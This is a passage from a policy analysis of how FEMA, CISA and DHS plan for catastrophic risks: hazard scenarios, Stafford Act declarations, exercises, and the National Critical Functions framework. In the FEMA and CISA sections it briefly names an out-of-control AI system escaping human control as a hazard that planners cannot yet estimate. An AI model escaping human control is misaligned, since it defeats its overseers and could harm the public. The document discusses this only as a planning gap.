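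Under the law's definition, which covers only human extinction, the climate chapter largely supports his view. Willis and colleagues found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill a quarter of humanity in a single event, and they consider a global catastrophe by 2050 unlikely. They also doubt that nuclear war or a pandemic would end the species. But they call the chance that projected warming threatens civilization or human existence "low, but not zero", and they cite scientists who warn that 2 to 3°C of warming by mid-century could commit the world to later disasters.

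Whether climate change poses a global catastrophic risk depends on the threshold used, so Pielke's point does not show that it poses none. The climate chapter's threshold, a quarter of humanity, is about 2 billion deaths. Elsewhere the assessment discusses a much lower one, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The chapter cites a projection of 529,000 extra deaths a year by 2050, and at that rate the total would pass 10 million in 19 years. The assessment notes that the lower threshold seems to be meant for sudden events, but its own concept of global catastrophe includes harm that builds up slowly.

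### Hired expertise and the follow-up

In his opening lines, Pielke credits DHS with publishing the assessment, and he explains in a footnote that RAND's center did the work. Both statements are fair. DHS found capable researchers, paid for a broad study and published findings that were sometimes unfavorable to official preparations. Few departments employ volcanologists, nuclear strategists and AI researchers, and hiring them through a standing center was probably faster than building an in-house staff.

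The department has often relied on RAND in this way. Its policy office had earlier commissioned RAND to design a method for describing and comparing homeland security threats. The Science and Technology Directorate sponsored RAND's *Institutional Risk Analysis Maturity at the U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a study of how DHS organizations use risk analysis. The drawback is that the knowledge stays with the contractor, whose researchers move on to other work when a task ends.

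Public documents do not make clear which DHS office, if any, is responsible for following up the assessment. It may be the Science and Technology Directorate, which has an Emerging Risks and Technologies program that tries to spot new dangers across the department, according to an OECD case study. Another possibility is the Risk Analysis, Planning and Information Directorate, which appears in FEMA's review of its resilience work in 2024.

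FEMA's main annual publication on readiness, the National Preparedness Report, shows little sign of a connection to the catastrophic-risk assessment. The 2024 report covers only domestic preparedness (FEMA, 2024). It refers readers to the Director of National Intelligence for international threats and to two other DHS reports for homeland threats. It does not recommend the assessment there, although FEMA may have finished the text before RAND released the assessment.

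## FEMA's planning and response system

FEMA's own system for preparing for catastrophes is older than the 2022 law and separate from RAND's assessment. Congress required it in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, after the failed response to Hurricane Katrina. Officials identify the hazards that would strain the country most, set targets for coping with them, write plans, rehearse them and use them in real disasters. Lessons from the rehearsals and disasters should then improve the next plans.

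### From hazards to targets

Planning begins with the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, or THIRA. A state or large city names the hazards that concern it, describes their local effects, and sets targets for how much help it should be able to deliver and how quickly. It then compares those targets with what it can do now. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, states and localities must assess themselves every year to receive certain FEMA grants. The three main preparedness programs awarded almost $15 billion from fiscal year 2014 through 2024. Communities carry out a separate hazard assessment for their mitigation plans, as RAND researchers noted in 2024, so planning for response and planning to reduce damage start from different analyses.

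FEMA applied the method to the whole country in its *2019 National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment* (2019). The agency listed 59 threats and hazards from 55 sources, then narrowed the list to the nine scenarios that would strain the country most. The public version includes seven: two earthquakes, three hurricanes, a pandemic and a severe solar storm. FEMA withheld the other two as too sensitive. It also assumed that responders would already be busy with floods, fires and hurricanes like those of recent years.

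FEMA's method for choosing scenarios tends to leave out the most extreme dangers. Analysts looked for incidents that had happened before, that experts considered realistic, or that federal planners had already taken seriously. When they found no modeling data for a catastrophic incident, they substituted a similar one that had data. This is understandable because planners need numbers, but it excludes some dangers because scientists know little about them. FEMA also listed no technological hazards because it reasoned that another incident would probably cause them, as when an earthquake breaks a dam. But a faulty software update or an out-of-control AI system could start a disaster on its own.

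FEMA also did not estimate how likely each scenario was. It looked for realistic events that would demand the most of the country. *Specific topics, 6/27/2022* (2022), a self-published note by someone who says they worked on the national THIRA, argues that the THIRA is therefore not a risk assessment. The note is a weak source, but FEMA's own account of its method supports it on this point. Officials can use the scenarios to work out how many patients a pandemic would produce, but not whether money would do more good spent on pandemics or earthquakes.

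### A national target in numbers

FEMA estimated that 48 million people would need outpatient care in the pandemic scenario, a figure it took from Health and Human Services' 2017 plan for pandemic influenza. A complete target would combine this number with a task and a deadline, such as treating that many patients within a set number of days. The 2019 document gives the number of patients but no deadline, because FEMA was still working out deadlines with other agencies.

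Washington State aims to provide shelter for 410,127 people and food and water for 1,274,327 within 60 days of an incident, according to the Washington Military Department. These targets are more precise than any disaster forecast can be, but planners can compare them with their stocks of cots and bottled water.

FEMA measures progress toward each national target by adding up what the affected states report they can do and dividing the total by the target, according to its *2022 National Preparedness Report*. If those states could treat a total of 12 million outpatients, they would have reached 25 percent of a target of 48 million. FEMA classes anything under 30 percent as far less than the national goal. By 2022 it had 28 national targets, up from 22 in 2019.

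The scores depend on communities grading themselves against goals they set. For 13 of the 15 targets FEMA required in 2021, more than half of the communities reported being at least 70 percent of the way to their goals. Among selected states that GAO examined in December 2025, the share of response targets that states reported they could meet ranged from 12 to 90 percent. Medical care was among the five targets furthest from completion in 2021, the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In its 2024 report, FEMA singled out mass care, public warning, infrastructure and cybersecurity for special attention.

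FEMA's method also assumes that places can help each other. In its 2020 report, quoted in the trade magazine Government Technology, FEMA concluded that the communities hit by a national catastrophe might not be fully prepared, but that the country as a whole was closer to its goals. This is reasonable for a hurricane in Florida, when Ohio can send ambulances, but much less so for a pandemic, when Ohio would need its own ambulances.

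### Interagency plans and their annexes

To meet the targets, agencies have to know who does what. The National Response Framework sets out their roles in general terms, and the Federal Interagency Operational Plans give the details for prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. Under the response plan, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency leads on hazardous materials, while FEMA gathers information and tracks available federal resources.

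Incident annexes adapt the plans to disasters that need special treatment. The nuclear and radiological annex covers both accidents and attacks, and the lead agency depends on the source of the radiation and whether the release was deliberate. In the biological annex, Health and Human Services leads the medical response and the FBI investigates a suspected attack, while FEMA coordinates the wider federal support. The power outage annex deals with the effects of a long blackout on water, fuel, hospitals and communications, while utilities and the Department of Energy concentrate on restoring power.

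All-hazards planning still takes some account of a disaster's cause. FEMA uses the same logistics and command structure each time, and the annexes add what is specific to radiation or disease. This is a sensible compromise, and it covers some of the threats in the 2022 law. The separate annex required by that law would go further, because planners would have to assume that several of the usual sources of help had failed.

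FEMA's planning is weaker for war. The National Preparedness Goal, which defines the capabilities the country should have, covers natural hazards, terrorism, pandemics, and cyber and industrial incidents. *Civil Defense in the 21st Century* (2026), from the nonprofit research organization CNA, points out that the goal has no distinct planning scenarios for a military attack by another country. FEMA has done more at the local level. The first two editions of its *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation*, the second published in 2010, dealt mainly with small terrorist devices. The third also covers nation-states' much larger weapons, as the trade site HSToday reported. The guidance helps a city decide when to shelter people and when to move them, but a city's plan assumes that other cities can still send help.

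FEMA also helps keep the government running by coordinating continuity planning across the executive branch. Each department decides which of its functions cannot stop, who takes over if its leaders die, and where its staff would work if they lost their offices. The national exercise in 2016 tested whether agencies could keep up essential functions during a disaster. President Jimmy Carter gave the new agency responsibility for civil defense as well as disaster relief in 1979, and continuity planning is one of the few parts of its work that officials originally designed for nuclear war. It would be useful after any catastrophe in which people in part of the country could follow government instructions, though the government would still have to find food for the public.

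### What a Stafford Act declaration does

Most of FEMA's power comes from the Stafford Act. After a disaster, a governor or tribal leader normally tells the President that the damage exceeds what the state or tribe can handle. If the President declares a major disaster or an emergency, FEMA can spend from the Disaster Relief Fund. It can send supplies, pay for public rebuilding and give money to families, although an emergency declaration allows fewer kinds of aid.

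The declaration also lets FEMA assign work to other departments. The Act allows the President to direct any federal agency to use its people and equipment for the response, and FEMA does this through work orders called mission assignments. No other part of DHS has a comparable way to direct work across the government. According to GAO, FEMA issued 1,017 mission assignments for Hurricane Helene in 2024, including debris clearance by the Army Corps of Engineers and water testing by the Environmental Protection Agency. FEMA generally reimburses the agencies. The Corps reported receiving more than $338 million for 34 assignments within about a month of the storm.

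The Act's definitions limit this power. A major disaster must be a natural catastrophe or, whatever the cause, a fire, flood or explosion. Congress narrowed the definition in 1988, after President Carter had used disaster law for chemical waste at Love Canal and for Cuban refugees arriving in Florida. In 1989, President George H. W. Bush refused a declaration for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. An emergency is defined much more broadly, as any occasion on which the President decides that states need federal help.

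A supereruption or an asteroid impact would clearly qualify as a major disaster, and a nuclear strike would qualify as an explosion. A cyberattack that shut down the grid without starting a fire would probably justify only an emergency declaration. It is less clear whether an engineered disease would count as a natural catastrophe. These distinctions matter because the Act caps emergency aid at $5 million per declaration unless the President decides that more is necessary and reports to Congress.

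| | Major disaster | Emergency | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying events | Natural catastrophes; fires, floods and explosions from any cause | Any occasion when the President finds that federal help is needed | No fixed definition |
| Usual start | Request from a governor or tribal leader | The same, or the President alone if the responsibility is mainly federal | Order from the President or Secretary, or a request from another agency |
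| Who pays for FEMA's help | Disaster Relief Fund | Disaster Relief Fund | Usually the agency that asked for it |
| FEMA's hold over other agencies | Mission assignments | Mission assignments | Agreements, unless the President gives orders |

### Incidents without a declaration

FEMA often works without a declaration, and did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's study of such incidents. The President can name a lead agency, or the agencies involved can agree on one, and that agency can then ask for FEMA's planners and coordinators. FEMA may cut back its help if it needs the staff for its legal duties.

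The 2001 anthrax attacks show how badly a disaster response can go when FEMA has no clear role. Letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. FEMA gave the Capitol Police technical advice but had no formal authority to coordinate the response in the Senate. Nobody set up a command structure for the first couple of days, and the police board eventually hired an outside consultant to run the operation. Most of those involved did not know that the federal response plan could have helped them.

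The response to Ebola in 2014 went better. When the first patient fell ill in Texas, President Barack Obama appointed a FEMA coordinator to make sure federal help reached Dallas. FEMA also led planning, with the Pentagon, Health and Human Services and the US foreign aid agency, for an outbreak in Mexico or Central America that might cross the border. FEMA can therefore plan for a danger that begins abroad when the President wants it to. But it still mainly prepared for the virus's arrival, while health and aid agencies fought the outbreak at its source.

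The closest precedent for a global technological threat may be the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers would fail because they recorded years with only two digits. In February 1998, President Bill Clinton created a White House council to get agencies and companies to repair their systems. FEMA chaired the council's working group on emergency services, wrote a supplement to the federal response plan and prepared for several systems to fail at once. This arrangement made good use of FEMA by having it prepare for failures while the White House managed prevention. However, the Year 2000 problem had a certain date and a known remedy, and most catastrophic risks have neither.

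### COVID-19 in 2020

FEMA included a pandemic among its nine national scenarios in July 2019, about six months before COVID-19 reached the United States. *Specific topics* accuses FEMA of failing to anticipate the pandemic. That seems too harsh, since FEMA had named the danger and estimated the number of patients. But the country had not used the estimate to secure enough masks, tests and trained staff.

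The Department of Health and Human Services led the response to COVID-19 at first, as federal pandemic plans specified, and FEMA supported it. Health Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and chaired the White House task force until Vice President Mike Pence took over in late February. On March 13, President Donald Trump declared an emergency for the whole country without waiting for governors to request it, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as the first declaration of its kind. FEMA took over coordination of the federal response on March 19.

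Once FEMA was in charge, money and help moved quickly. The President approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states, the District of Columbia, five territories and three tribal nations, the first for an infectious disease. The Army Corps of Engineers turned convention centers into hospitals, and FEMA paid for National Guard troops who worked at testing sites and food banks. Through Project Air Bridge, FEMA also paid to fly protective equipment from overseas factories, cutting delivery from weeks to days. In return, private distributors had to sell about half of the equipment in places the government considered most in need. In August, the President made up to $44 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund available to supplement unemployment benefits.

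Supplies remained the main weakness. States bid against each other, and sometimes against the federal government, for masks and ventilators. The DHS Inspector General reported in 2021 that the system FEMA used to track requests contained unreliable data, and that FEMA had a documented process for allocating ventilators but not for protective equipment. Some of the help did not match what was needed. The hospital ship *Comfort* sailed to New York with 1,000 beds and treated fewer than 200 patients, partly because the Navy had first intended it for people without the virus.

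Other agencies were responsible for the most damaging early mistakes in the COVID-19 response. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, and the national stockpile, which Health and Human Services managed, had far too few masks. Putting FEMA in charge sooner would probably have improved the supply effort, but it would not have fixed the test kits.

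The pandemic also showed the limits of disaster relief that depends on help from unaffected places. In the spring of 2020, supplies were scarce nearly everywhere. Foreign manufacturers had to supply customers in their own countries, and neighboring states had their own outbreaks. FEMA could distribute scarce supplies more fairly, but it could do little to end the shortages. It was also still responding to hurricanes and other storms.

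Officials had some warning that leadership would be a problem. In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an influenza pandemic spreading to the United States from China. Participants were unsure how HHS and FEMA would divide their responsibilities. In 2020, FEMA canceled most of its national exercise on cybersecurity because its staff were busy with the COVID-19 pandemic.

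### Rehearsing asteroids and solar storms

Between 2013 and 2024, NASA and FEMA held five joint exercises on asteroid impacts. These are the best evidence that FEMA can plan for a threat that is global, unfamiliar and possibly years away. In the exercises, NASA estimated a hypothetical asteroid's path and chance of impact, and FEMA worked through what the government would have to tell the public and do on the ground.

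The organizers varied how much warning the participants had. In the 2016 exercise, an imaginary asteroid of about 100 to 250 meters had a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth four years after its discovery. The chance rose to 65 percent and then, after a gap in observations, to 100 percent, with the impact likely in or near southern California. There was too little time to deflect the asteroid, so the participants had to consider evacuating the Los Angeles area. The 2022 exercise gave only six months' warning of an impact near Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and showed that the United States could not have launched a mission soon enough to stop the asteroid. It was the first of the exercises to include state and local officials.

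In the April 2024 exercise, which had a much longer horizon, nearly 100 people from American agencies and foreign partners considered an asteroid with a 72 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. They did not know exactly how large it was, and the Sun would hide it from telescopes for the next seven months. Many wanted to send a spacecraft to find out more, but they doubted that anyone would pay for one before the danger was more certain.

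NASA's report on the exercise found that officials did not understand how the government would make such decisions or how much risk it would accept. It also found that the country was poorly prepared to launch a mission quickly, that governments needed to coordinate their public messages better, and that nobody had defined a plan for managing an asteroid disaster. That last gap is disappointing after five exercises. Still, the exercise revealed, at little cost, problems that an ordinary disaster plan would miss. NASA supplied the knowledge of asteroids that FEMA lacked, so FEMA could take part without developing that expertise itself.

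A 2024 exercise on severe solar storms, which could disrupt satellites and power grids across much of the world, had similar results. Scientists could describe the hazard better than the government could decide what to do about it. Participants from more than 30 departments and agencies met at a Maryland laboratory and at FEMA's regional office in Denver. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Space Weather TTX Report Summary* (2025) concluded that agencies needed to coordinate better so that their warnings would explain the likely effects on infrastructure. A briefing to the National Academies (2025) listed a more basic need for a process to decide when and how to alert the government's senior leaders, which officials were already working on.

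### What happens to the lessons

FEMA supported 71 exercises in 2024, from local drills to federal ones, according to GAO. The national exercises are the largest, and since 2014 they have covered earthquakes, hurricanes, terrorism and cyberattacks. None of the scenarios the Congressional Research Service describes involves a catastrophe affecting most of the world. The cyberattack in the current exercise comes closest to a worldwide technological danger, but the exercise concentrates on consequences inside the United States. Its participants include the state of Colorado and the association of investor-owned electric utilities.

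FEMA's guidance calls for every exercise to produce lessons, corrective actions and a plan for improvement. But GAO found in May 2020 that FEMA had no formal mechanism for tracking these results, according to the Congressional Research Service's July 2026 overview. Without one, an agency could discover a fault in one exercise, fail to fix it and find it again years later. Reese and Stienstra (2021) suggested in *National Preparedness* that Congress might change how FEMA finds and corrects such gaps.

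DHS accepted GAO's recommendation and set up a Continuous Improvement Program and an Issue Resolution System, which prioritize after-action reports and give staff deadlines for completing them. In June 2026, FEMA (2026) also asked to keep collecting after-action reports and improvement plans from organizations in its exercise program. The 2020 finding therefore no longer fully describes how FEMA works. The Congressional Research Service still warns that FEMA could lose the benefit of its national exercises without better accountability, and outsiders cannot easily check whether this is happening because the results are secret.

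Other departments also run large exercises. The Department of Energy tests responses to energy emergencies, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tests responses to health emergencies. The law does not require them to coordinate these with FEMA's national exercise, and their recommendations may never reach FEMA's planners. This matters because an exercise can uncover a problem that involves more than one department, as Crimson Contagion did with HHS and DHS. A home for catastrophic-risk coordination would need to collect such findings from across the government and keep following up with the responsible agencies.

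### Consequences, causes and the six tests

FEMA's supporters can reply, in line with all-hazards planning, that a response agency needs to know a disaster's consequences more than its cause. FEMA chose its national targets partly because they apply to many hazards beyond those on its list. This is a good argument for the way FEMA prepares, but causes still affect the response. A school gymnasium can shelter people after an earthquake. During a pandemic, the same shelter could spread the disease, and after a nuclear explosion it could be safer to stay indoors nearby than to drive there. The cause also affects which Stafford Act declaration the President can make. The argument is weaker still for a coordination home, where someone has to compare the chances of different disasters and decide how much to spend on preventing each one.

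FEMA plans for a wider range of threats than its reputation as a hurricane agency suggests. It has planned for pandemics, solar storms, nuclear explosions and asteroids, but its public scenarios leave out technological hazards and its national goal includes little about war. Its analysts are skilled at modeling the effects of known disasters. For the 2019 assessment, they reviewed 216 models and tools from across the government. They did not estimate how likely the scenarios were, which was also the most difficult part of RAND's assessment.

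After a declaration, FEMA can task almost any agency and draw on billions of dollars, but until then it mostly has grants, advice and invitations to exercises. Some of the grants reduce future damage. In 2021, one program alone offered $1 billion for projects such as flood barriers and stronger infrastructure. These projects protect American communities from a hazard but don't make the hazard less likely. FEMA could not, for example, persuade a foreign laboratory to handle viruses more safely.

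Its time horizon is short for the same reason. FEMA staff can think 14 years ahead, as the 2024 asteroid exercise showed, but grants run on annual cycles and most targets concern the days and months after a disaster. The system has lasted longer than many government programs. FEMA dates from 1979, survived its move into DHS in 2003, and has been legally required to run the current system since 2006, though Congress is now considering bills to change the agency. The White House can also redirect much of the work without a change in the law, by choosing what FEMA rehearses and when it takes charge.

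## The National Risk Management Center and the National Critical Functions

FEMA plans for what people will need when power, water and transport fail. The National Risk Management Center (NRMC), a unit of CISA, studies how those failures start and spread from one system to another. Its main tool is a list of 55 National Critical Functions that the whole country relies on, such as supplying water. DHS can use the list to compare a hurricane, a cyberattack and a solar storm by the services each would interrupt.

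### From lists of assets to functions

DHS began by trying to list what it had to protect. Soon after September 11, Congress defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would seriously harm security, the economy or public health. DHS then asked states to nominate sites. The resulting database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It included nuclear plants and dams, but also petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations separately.

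Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a separate, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. DHS later judged nominated assets by the deaths, economic losses, evacuations and damage to national security that their loss might cause. By May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. Some states declined to take part because of the cost, or because they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed.

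An asset's importance depends on what else is working, a problem that better record-keeping would not have solved. A small factory that is the only source of a part may matter more than a large power station that others can replace. The Congressional Research Service traces the difficulty of identifying critical assets back to the Second World War, when Allied planners struggled to find the industrial sites whose destruction would cripple the enemy's economy. The enemy often worked around the damage.

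Water supply shows why this matters for cascading failures. A treatment plant needs electricity, chemicals, control software and trained staff. Guards and fences protect the plant, but the taps can still run dry if a distant chemical supplier closes. To keep the water running, someone has to trace everything the service depends on, most of which belongs to other industries.

Digital services have made these chains longer. In October 2025, an internal fault in one region of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted the payment service Venmo, Delta Air Lines, AT&T and banks abroad. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, described the outage in testimony to a House subcommittee. A list of important assets might include both the data center and a bank without recording that the bank depends on the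 data center.

Federal policy had been moving in this direction since 2013, when President Obama issued a directive that emphasized keeping services running through any hazard. The directive required DHS to analyze how the sectors depend on each other.

### The center and its models

Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen announced the NRMC in July 2018, a few months before Congress created CISA. The center took over the department's infrastructure analysts and their modeling program, the National Infrastructure Simulation and Analysis Center. That program grew out of work at Sandia and Los Alamos national laboratories, and Congress wrote it into law in 2001 in the act that defined critical infrastructure.

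The modelers simulate systems such as power grids and pipelines, then remove parts to see what else stops working. Before a hurricane, for example, they can lay the forecast over a map of substations and estimate which hospitals and water plants would lose power. These models work best for familiar hazards, because engineers can check them against past storms.

In late 2024, before CISA's recent staff cuts, the center had four subdivisions, according to CISA's *National Risk Management Center*. They covered analytical tools, election security, risk analysis for CISA and its partners, and strategic foresight. The foresight group, whose job was to forecast risks and develop ways to reduce them, came closest to the work the 2022 Act requires.

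### The 55 functions

CISA released the list of National Critical Functions on April 30, 2019, after consulting all 16 infrastructure sectors, the federal agencies responsible for them, and a council of state and local governments (CISA 2019). A function belongs on the list if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the country. Corruption matters because a service can fail while it is still running. For example, an election fails if voters have good reason to think someone altered the results, even if all the machines work.

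| Group | Number of functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Internet routing; satellite access; positioning, navigation and timing |
| Distribute | 9 | Transmitting electricity; moving cargo by rail; maintaining supply chains |
| Manage | 24 | Medical care; elections; payments; emergency management |
| Supply | 13 | Water; food; housing; generating electricity; refining fuel |

The list of National Critical Functions extends beyond physical infrastructure to include operating government, educating and training people, and preserving constitutional rights. It also covers the basic needs in the 2022 Act, so planners writing the Act's relief annex could use it to work out which services have to return first. Water pumps, for example, can't run until they have power.

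### A solar storm and the timing signal

Bob Kolasky, who then led the center, described its method in a 2021 memorandum to infrastructure officials and companies, *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*. One of the functions is providing positioning, navigation and timing, which Americans get mainly from the satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS). In 2019, CISA used this function as an example of one that space weather could disrupt.

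Analysts begin by breaking the function into parts. For GPS, these might be building the satellites, controlling them from the ground, broadcasting the signal and receiving it. By the end of 2021 the center had identified 3,319 subfunctions across the 55 functions, about 60 each, though other agencies and companies were still checking the results. The center planned to break these down further into particular systems, assets and components.

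The next step is to map dependencies in both directions. Power grids use the satellites' timing signal to stay synchronized, and financial networks use it to time transactions. The ground stations that control the satellites in turn need electricity and communications. A storm that damaged both the grid and the satellites could do more harm than the two failures would separately, because each would slow the repair of the other.

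Analysts also look for weaknesses that could turn a local fault into a national one. Kolasky lists 14, including single points of failure, reliance on a few providers, and many users' dependence on a common technology, such as satellite timing.

They then assume a disruption, such as a storm that interrupts the signal for three days, and estimate how far each dependent function would degrade. They use this to estimate the deaths, economic losses, effects on agencies' missions and damage to public confidence. The length of the disruption can greatly change the result. Many users have backup clocks that stay accurate for a while, so they might barely notice an outage of a few hours but would notice one that lasted a week.

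Finally, the center compares scenarios by likelihood, vulnerability and consequence. The comparison could work as follows, using invented numbers. A severe storm has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, a 50 percent chance of disabling the function if it happens, and a cost of $100 billion if it does. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year. A cyberattack with a 20 percent yearly chance, a 10 percent chance of disabling the function and a cost of $5 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year, so the storm ranks higher even though it is much rarer.

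That ranking depends heavily on the 1 percent. According to Kolasky, the center generally bases likelihood on how often a hazard occurs or on what adversaries want and can do. Neither kind of evidence exists for an AI system that escapes human control, and RAND's researchers had the same difficulty in 2024. The functions help analysts assess consequences much better, but they don't help them estimate likelihood.

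The center can avoid part of this problem by first asking which outcomes the country could not tolerate, then searching for anything that could cause them. This method suits unprecedented threats because the search can begin before anyone knows how likely they are. However, the memorandum's illustrative thresholds are low: $500 million in lost business, or 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. One of the 2024 assessment's thresholds for global catastrophe is $10 trillion in damage, 20,000 times the memorandum's figure for lost business. CISA would have to add a much higher tier to separate dangers to civilization from serious but ordinary disruptions.

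### Pandemics, climate and new technologies

CISA used the functions to analyze how COVID-19 would affect infrastructure and to assess the wider effects of the 2021 cyberattack on the Colonial Pipeline Company, according to HSToday's *Stakeholders Say CISA’s Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program Does Not Reflect the Cyber*. The pipeline carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel, so its shutdown threatened road and air transport. In such emergencies the cause is already known, and the functions help officials decide which services to watch next.

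The most developed published application concerns climate change. RAND researchers working for DHS selected 27 priority functions and examined how eight hazards could disrupt them: flooding, sea-level rise, hurricanes, severe storms, extreme cold, extreme heat, wildfire and drought. They combined projected changes in each hazard with a scale for rating the risk to a function, according to PreventionWeb's *Assessing risk to the national critical functions as a result of climate*. WaterISAC's *RAND Report* (2024) informed water utilities of an updated study, which found that climate change put the water supply at risk of major or critical disruption by 2100.

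This design suits gradual threats such as drought and heat, because their effects on reservoirs and power lines are easier to predict than the date of a climate catastrophe. It also gives officials a place to start, since a finding about water concerns particular agencies and utilities. But the analysis counts harm only if it affects an American function. A famine abroad would be included through its effects on trade and supply chains, although most of the deaths would be in other countries.

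A companion study, *Mitigating Risk That Climate Change Poses to the National Critical Functions* (Resetar, Lauland and colleagues, 2024), examined ways to reduce the risk to four functions: supply chains, insurance, emergency management and public safety. Five years after CISA published the list of functions, this study by a DHS contractor still called for new tools to show how an investment in one function would benefit others and to choose among possible measures. A coordinating office would need those calculations to divide a budget.

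The center also applied the method to technological threats, and by 2021 it had analyzed which functions an electromagnetic pulse attack would affect. A nuclear weapon exploding high above the country could produce such a pulse and damage electronics over a huge area without directly killing anyone. Protecting individual assets is a poor defense because so many sites would fail together, so it helps to know which functions could continue and which would bring down others if they failed. Kolasky reports the work but not its results.

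The center was also studying the move to post-quantum algorithms, new forms of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that now protects payments, software updates and private records. Many functions depend on this one technology. Experts understand the weakness and know roughly how to fix it, which is unusual for an emerging threat, so the analysts' main task is to find which functions need to change first.

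AI fits the method less well. *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that CISA's October 2026 strategy promises national analysis to secure new technologies "including superintelligence and quantum computing". But the strategy mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, regards AI as something that infrastructure produces and supports, and the data centers and networks beneath it as probably critical (GovCIO Media & Research, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). That view is reasonable for an agency that protects computers and cables, but it leaves open who would analyze an AI system that caused harm while the data center worked perfectly.

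### What GAO heard in 2022

For a March 2022 report on how CISA set its infrastructure priorities, GAO interviewed federal officials and outside organizations. Most had little involvement with the National Critical Functions, had not heard of them, or did not understand their goals. They could not tell how the framework related to choosing priority infrastructure, how it affected their planning, or where their own organizations fit. Only seven of the 25 infrastructure owners and operators interviewed both knew of the list and supported it, according to SC Media's *DHS, CISA must better coordinate with stakeholders to protect critical infrastructure*.

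CISA officials replied that people with local operational duties were the least likely to know the framework, which was meant for analyzing risks across sectors. This is a fair answer for a water plant manager, who can do the job without knowing that "supply water" is a National Critical Function. It is less convincing for federal agencies, since CISA needed them to check its breakdowns of the functions and act on its findings. The interviews were too few to represent the country, but the confusion among people who worked on infrastructure policy was a bad sign three years after the launch.

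GAO recommended that CISA involve these groups more fully and document the framework's goals, and DHS agreed. In 2022 few people outside CISA understood the framework, although it was better suited to cascading risks than the older asset list. People understood the list, but according to the Congressional Research Service, CISA and others told GAO that its results were of little use.

### National Security Memorandum 22

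President Joe Biden strengthened CISA's position on April 30, 2024, when he issued National Security Memorandum 22. The memorandum replaced Obama's 2013 directive and put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of carrying out infrastructure policy. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* explains that the Secretary acts through the director of CISA, who serves as National Coordinator for the Security and Resilience of Critical Infrastructure.

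The memorandum kept the 16 sectors and the federal agency responsible for each, such as the Department of Energy for the power grid. It also set up a recurring process in which each agency assesses the risks to its sector and writes a plan for managing them, CISA assesses the risks that cross sectors, and the Secretary sends the President a national plan every two years. This process does most of what a coordination home would do for infrastructure. It has regular assessments, a named coordinator, assigned agencies and a way to report to the President, and it repeats much more often than the ten-year assessment in the 2022 Act.

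Under the memorandum, CISA also had to identify "Systemically Important Entities", the organizations whose failure could cause cascading harm nationwide. Federal agencies were to use that list when deciding whom to help and what to require. This partly revived the earlier interest in lists, but with organizations chosen for their effect on the larger system.

The memorandum's practical force is now uncertain. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* warned that its requirements might not continue under President Trump's second administration. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still called CISA the designated national coordinator. As of December 2026, no public order revoking the memorandum is readily available, although a White House review of infrastructure policy could lead to its replacement. The sector agencies would probably keep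 their duties without the memorandum, because Congress put those duties into law, but the two-year cycle and the coordinator's place in it are less secure.

Even a cycle that stays in force can produce little if nobody checks the results. DHS leads or jointly leads ten of the 16 sectors, and CISA does the work in nine of them, including communications. The latest publicly available plan for communications dates from 2015, according to Montgomery. CISA gave GAO a new plan in September 2025 but does not appear to have published it. In 2021, GAO recommended that CISA assess whether its help to that sector was effective, and CISA had not completed that work by April 2026. Montgomery is a forceful critic of the cuts at CISA, but these delays began before the cuts.

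### The turn to about 100 companies

CISA's leaders have since moved toward much narrower priorities. Andersen told an airport security conference that the agency was turning from broad sectors to the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. He argued that this would give CISA a manageable number of targets to defend. His concern is reasonable, since an agency that treats 16 sectors and thousands of subfunctions as vital still has to decide which to work on first.

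By November 2026 CISA had chosen about 100 companies for talks on strengthening their systems. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how it chose them. A government working group first listed companies that provide the functions most important to the economy, public health and safety, national security and defense. CISA then checked this list against five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, including where they had already gained a foothold. Companies that appeared in both became the first priority.

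The method therefore still uses functions, though mainly at the start, and returns to dependencies at the end. Andersen said that if CISA chose a port, it would also need to talk to the port's energy and telecommunications providers. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reports that Andersen made understanding risky interdependencies one of the agency's goals for fiscal year 2027 in a November 2 memo to CISA's leaders.

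The intelligence step makes the biggest difference for catastrophic risk. It makes sense for cyberattacks, because attackers choose their targets, but not for solar storms or volcanic eruptions. A company that makes most of the country's supply of a vital chemical would not be in the first group if it had attracted no foreign hackers, even if its loss in an earthquake would stop water treatment in several states.

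| | Asset list | National Critical Functions | Priority companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Sites and systems that states nominate | 55 services the country relies on | Companies that provide vital functions |
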